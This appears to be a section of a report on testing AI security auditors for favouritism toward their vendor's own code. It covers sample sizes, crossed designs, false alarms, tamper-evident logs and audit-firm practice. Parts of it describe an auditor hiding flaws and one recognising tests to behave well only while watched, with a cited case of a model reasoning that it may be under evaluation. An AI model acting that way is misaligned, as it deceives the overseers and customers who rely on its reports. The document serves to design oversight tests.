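In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code but described its author as either a newly hired junior developer or a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. Llama 3.3's detection rate for vulnerable C and C++ samples was 17.6 percentage points higher when the code was attributed to the junior developer than when it was attributed to the engineer. The model had been given no reason to protect the engineer, so an auditor that is more lenient toward code under a famous name hasn't necessarily been captured by the vendor.

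A small average effect can also hide many changed verdicts that mostly cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate changed by only 0.7 points, but 27 of its verdicts on vulnerable code changed, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. A tester should count changed verdicts and compare averages, and should submit some code twice under the same name to see how many verdicts change by chance. Shahriar and colleagues varied seniority and reputation, so their results don't show how a model responds to the name of its own vendor.

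Removing the name may not be enough if an auditor can recognise the code's style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked five models whether they had written particular programs. After adjusting for some models' tendency to answer yes, accuracy was between 49 and 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When asked to choose their own program from a pair, most models tended to pick the longer one.

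One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, preferred its own solutions when it judged quality with authorship hidden. The preference disappeared when Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type labels, standardised the formatting and renamed local variables, so the model had apparently been responding to style. A tester who finds favouritism should therefore repeat the test on standardised code.

Standardising code doesn't fully blind an auditor to who wrote it, however. A classifier trained to identify authors could still do so for most of the standardised programs. A vendor could probably train its auditor to recognise code written by the vendor's own model.

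### Changing the payer

In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues could compare the work of 15 audit firms under the old and new rules, but those rules differed in more than who paid. To isolate the effect of who pays, a tester would have to keep the fee, scope, deadline and supervision the same, much as the study of Standard & Poor's compared ratings before and after borrowers began to pay.

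This is easier with an AI auditor than with people, because the tester can also hold the model version and its instructions constant. If the vendor updates the model during the test, the comparison is invalid.

### Patterns in finished reports

An outsider with enough reports can look for suspicious patterns without planting anything. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors' readings bunched just below the pollution limit. Only about 10 percent of back-check readings fell in that range, across all pollutants, and the auditors' readings were 27 percentage points more likely to fall there. If the readings had bunched because plants spent only as much on cleaning as the limit required, or because the regulator chose a limit that most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have bunched there too.

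The same comparison would work for software flaws whose severity scores bunch at 6.9, just below "high". A second person can score the same flaws without seeing the first scores. If the scores bunch there because the company has already repaired the flaws rated high, both sets will be low. If the auditor has been marking serious flaws down, the second set will be higher.

Near-identical wording in audit reports is easy to disguise, so a better test is to submit two trial companies that differ in a way that should change the result. One might have cancelled a departed engineer's password while the other left it active. If both get the same finding, the auditor probably didn't check whether the password still worked.

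Adverse opinions are harder to interpret. Suppose 20 percent of an auditor's clients leave after an adverse opinion and 8 percent after a clean one. This suggests that clients punish bad news, but the auditor gave it anyway, so it may be the most honest firm in the market. An auditor is more worrying if it never gives an adverse opinion while other firms lose clients for doing so. If a client leaves and its next auditor gives a clean opinion even though the client has repaired nothing, the client has probably shopped for that opinion.

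Measuring the share of findings that reach the published report requires a reliable count of the original findings. Without revealing anything useful to attackers, an auditor could publish how many flaws it recorded, how many it confirmed and how many it left out, with a reason for each group of omissions. An independent reviewer could then examine a random sample of the omissions.

### How many seeded flaws does a test need?

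Suppose a tester suspects that a vendor's AI auditor goes easy on code that the vendor's own model wrote. The tester wants to be able to distinguish 80 percent detection on rivals' code from 70 percent on the vendor's. The number of flaws needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false accusation to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 flaws in each group. To distinguish 80 percent from 75 percent, the tester would need about 1,090 in each group.

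Existing studies are much smaller. Blain and Noiseux tested self-review on 89 proven flaws, so their 79 percent detection rate has an uncertainty range of about 70 to 87 percent.

The formula also assumes that each flaw is a separate trial. If the tester puts five flaws in each program, an auditor that misreads one program may miss several at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same program, the number of flaws required rises by 40 percent, to about 410 per group.

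Even a clear ten-point gap wouldn't prove bias, because the flaws in the vendor's code might be harder to find. The remedy is a crossed design, in which two vendors' auditors each examine both vendors' code:

| Explanation | Auditor | Detection on A's code | Detection on B's code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's code is harder | A's | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| | B's | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| A's auditor favours A | A's | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
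| | B's | 80% | 80% | None |

The measure of bias is the difference between the two auditors' gaps. It is zero if the code is simply harder and ten points if A's auditor is biased. This measure combines four uncertain percentages instead of two, so it needs more data. The required sample is now 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 540 flaws in each of the four cells.

Both auditors can examine the same flaws, so the tester has to prepare about 1,080 instead of 2,160. Sharing the flaws also removes some of the chance variation between the auditors, because they tend to catch the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. With a correlation of 0.3, similar to those measured between different vendors' models, about 380 flaws per cell would be enough.

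*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* has this crossed structure, although it measured whether programs worked after a review and not whether the reviewer reported security flaws:

| Who reviewed | Claude's programs that then worked | Codex's programs that then worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| Codex | 82.8% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both its own programs and Codex's, leading by 8.6 points on its own and 5.2 on Codex's. The difference between those leads comes to just four tasks out of 116, which could easily be chance, so the results are weak evidence that Codex was bad at handling a rival's code, even though the first column alone might suggest it.

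A crossed test has two limitations. If each vendor's auditor favours its own vendor, the test measures the sum of the two biases but not the size of each. Barkhordar and Thapa dealt with this by adding a judge from outside the pair. The test also can't distinguish an auditor that hides flaws from one that misses them because it shares the code-writing model's weaknesses.

To find out why a report missed a flaw, the tester needs the scanner's raw output. If the scanner flagged the flaw and the report omitted it, someone chose to leave it out. If the scanner never flagged it, the tester can run the same model with neutral instructions. If the model then finds the flaw, the vendor's instructions or settings are a likelier cause than a blind spot in the model.

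### Why false alarms matter

A detection rate means little without the share of clean programs the auditor wrongly flags, because an auditor that flagged every program would score 100 percent.

Detection and false-alarm rates often rise or fall together. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed code to a junior developer instead of a security engineer, Mistral Small 3's detection rate rose by 23.5 percentage points, but its false-alarm rate rose by 25.1. It flagged more code without getting any better at distinguishing vulnerable samples from harmless ones. Across all eight models, about half of the flagged samples were vulnerable. Flagging at random would have done about as well, because half of all the samples in the test were vulnerable.

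False alarms also help explain a gap in detection. If an auditor finds more flaws and raises more false alarms in a rival's code, it is probably applying a stricter standard to the rival. If its false-alarm rate is the same for both vendors, the more likely explanation is code that is harder to audit or a shared blind spot.

Finding clean programs is difficult because nobody can be certain that a program has no flaws. A practical substitute is to repair a known flaw in a program and check whether the auditor still reports that flaw.

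### How an auditor might recognise a test

An auditor that can recognize a test could behave well during the test and badly the rest of the time, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. It might recognize a test because a planted flaw doesn't match the surrounding code, or because a new customer has submitted 500 short programs in one afternoon. The model may behave differently during tests even if no one at the vendor planned it. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning often included statements that it might be under evaluation.

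Testers also give away answers by accident. In an early version of one experiment, Barkhordar and Thapa listed two authors' names in the same order as their programs. Most of the models scored between 86 and 99 percent, but they could have done so using the order alone.

The most convincing seeded flaws are probably real mistakes that the vendor's own model has made, placed in ordinary projects and submitted through ordinary customers' accounts over several months. The vendor can agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they will happen, as with Gujarat's back-checks. The customers must make sure that no seeded flaw reaches a live system.

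Before the test, the tester can ask another model to pick out the seeded programs. If it succeeds, the auditor could too. Afterwards, the tester can compare the auditor's detection rate for seeded flaws with its rate for flaws later found by other means. A much higher rate for seeded flaws would suggest that the auditor recognised them as planted, or that they were too easy.

### Signed and attested records

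Most of these tests depend on records that the vendor keeps and could alter. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a safeguard. The auditing software signs each record and adds its digest, a short code that changes if the record does, to a log that can only grow. An outside witness keeps a code that summarises the whole log. If anyone later deletes or rewrites a finding, the log will no longer match the witness's code.

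A vendor can invent a record and then sign it. Only attested records, which come from secure hardware, can rule that out.

A log like this would expose a vendor that published only its cleanest scan, or that changed the reporting threshold after seeing the results.

Song's study had no original model output for the 360 reviews by the same model that wrote the work, only files that another session had copied out. In one run, 92 percent of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Without the original output, Song couldn't confirm that the descriptions were unedited and excluded the run. A vendor with the same gap in its records has little reason to mention it.

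When Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, reviewed its own readings of 3,413 public web addresses, it excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. Of those 82 readings, 74 had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A code scan that pauses when the customer's money runs out could also leave an incomplete record.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the check finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. They also want it to list the rules actually in force during the scan. They cite a safety package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, a fault that could not have been detected from its name and version number.

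Researchers have built prototypes that run AI benchmarks inside secure hardware. A purely mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer isn't yet practical for the largest models. Neither method shows that the auditor's judgement was sound, so even a vendor with perfect records would still need to have its auditor tested on deliberately planted flaws.

### What companies publish today

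Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many flaws their scanners have found, and Anthropic also cites benchmark scores. These figures are some evidence of the scanners' ability but not of their even-handedness. Neither company appears to have published a comparison of how its scanner treats its own model's code and a rival's, or the number of confirmed findings about its own systems that it has left out of public reports.

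Certisyn published one of the more useful examples, a test of its own checking software in 2,940 evaluations covering four kinds of fault. It reports the weakest fault the software can detect in each category, and it lets outsiders rerun a sample of the checks. The software raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 5 percent. But the study didn't involve AI agents, and Certisyn designed and ran it.

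Large accounting firms have had much longer to develop such measures. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the British audit regulator, examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC manage the automated tools they use in financial audits. All six had processes for testing a tool before staff used it widely. But the regulator found "no formal monitoring" to measure how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes.

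Only two of the firms recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form. Most retested a tool only when somebody changed it, though one required a new test at least every three years. A tool that passed its first test could therefore perform badly for some clients without the firm noticing.

Six of Britain's largest audit firms couldn't say how much the tools affected the quality of their audits. This doesn't show that the tools made audits worse, and the FRC thinks they could make audits considerably better. But if these firms don't measure the effect under a regulator's supervision, a buyer shouldn't assume that a small security firm using a vendor's model does. The FRC's evidence dates from 2024, and the firms said they were working on better monitoring, so some may have introduced it since.
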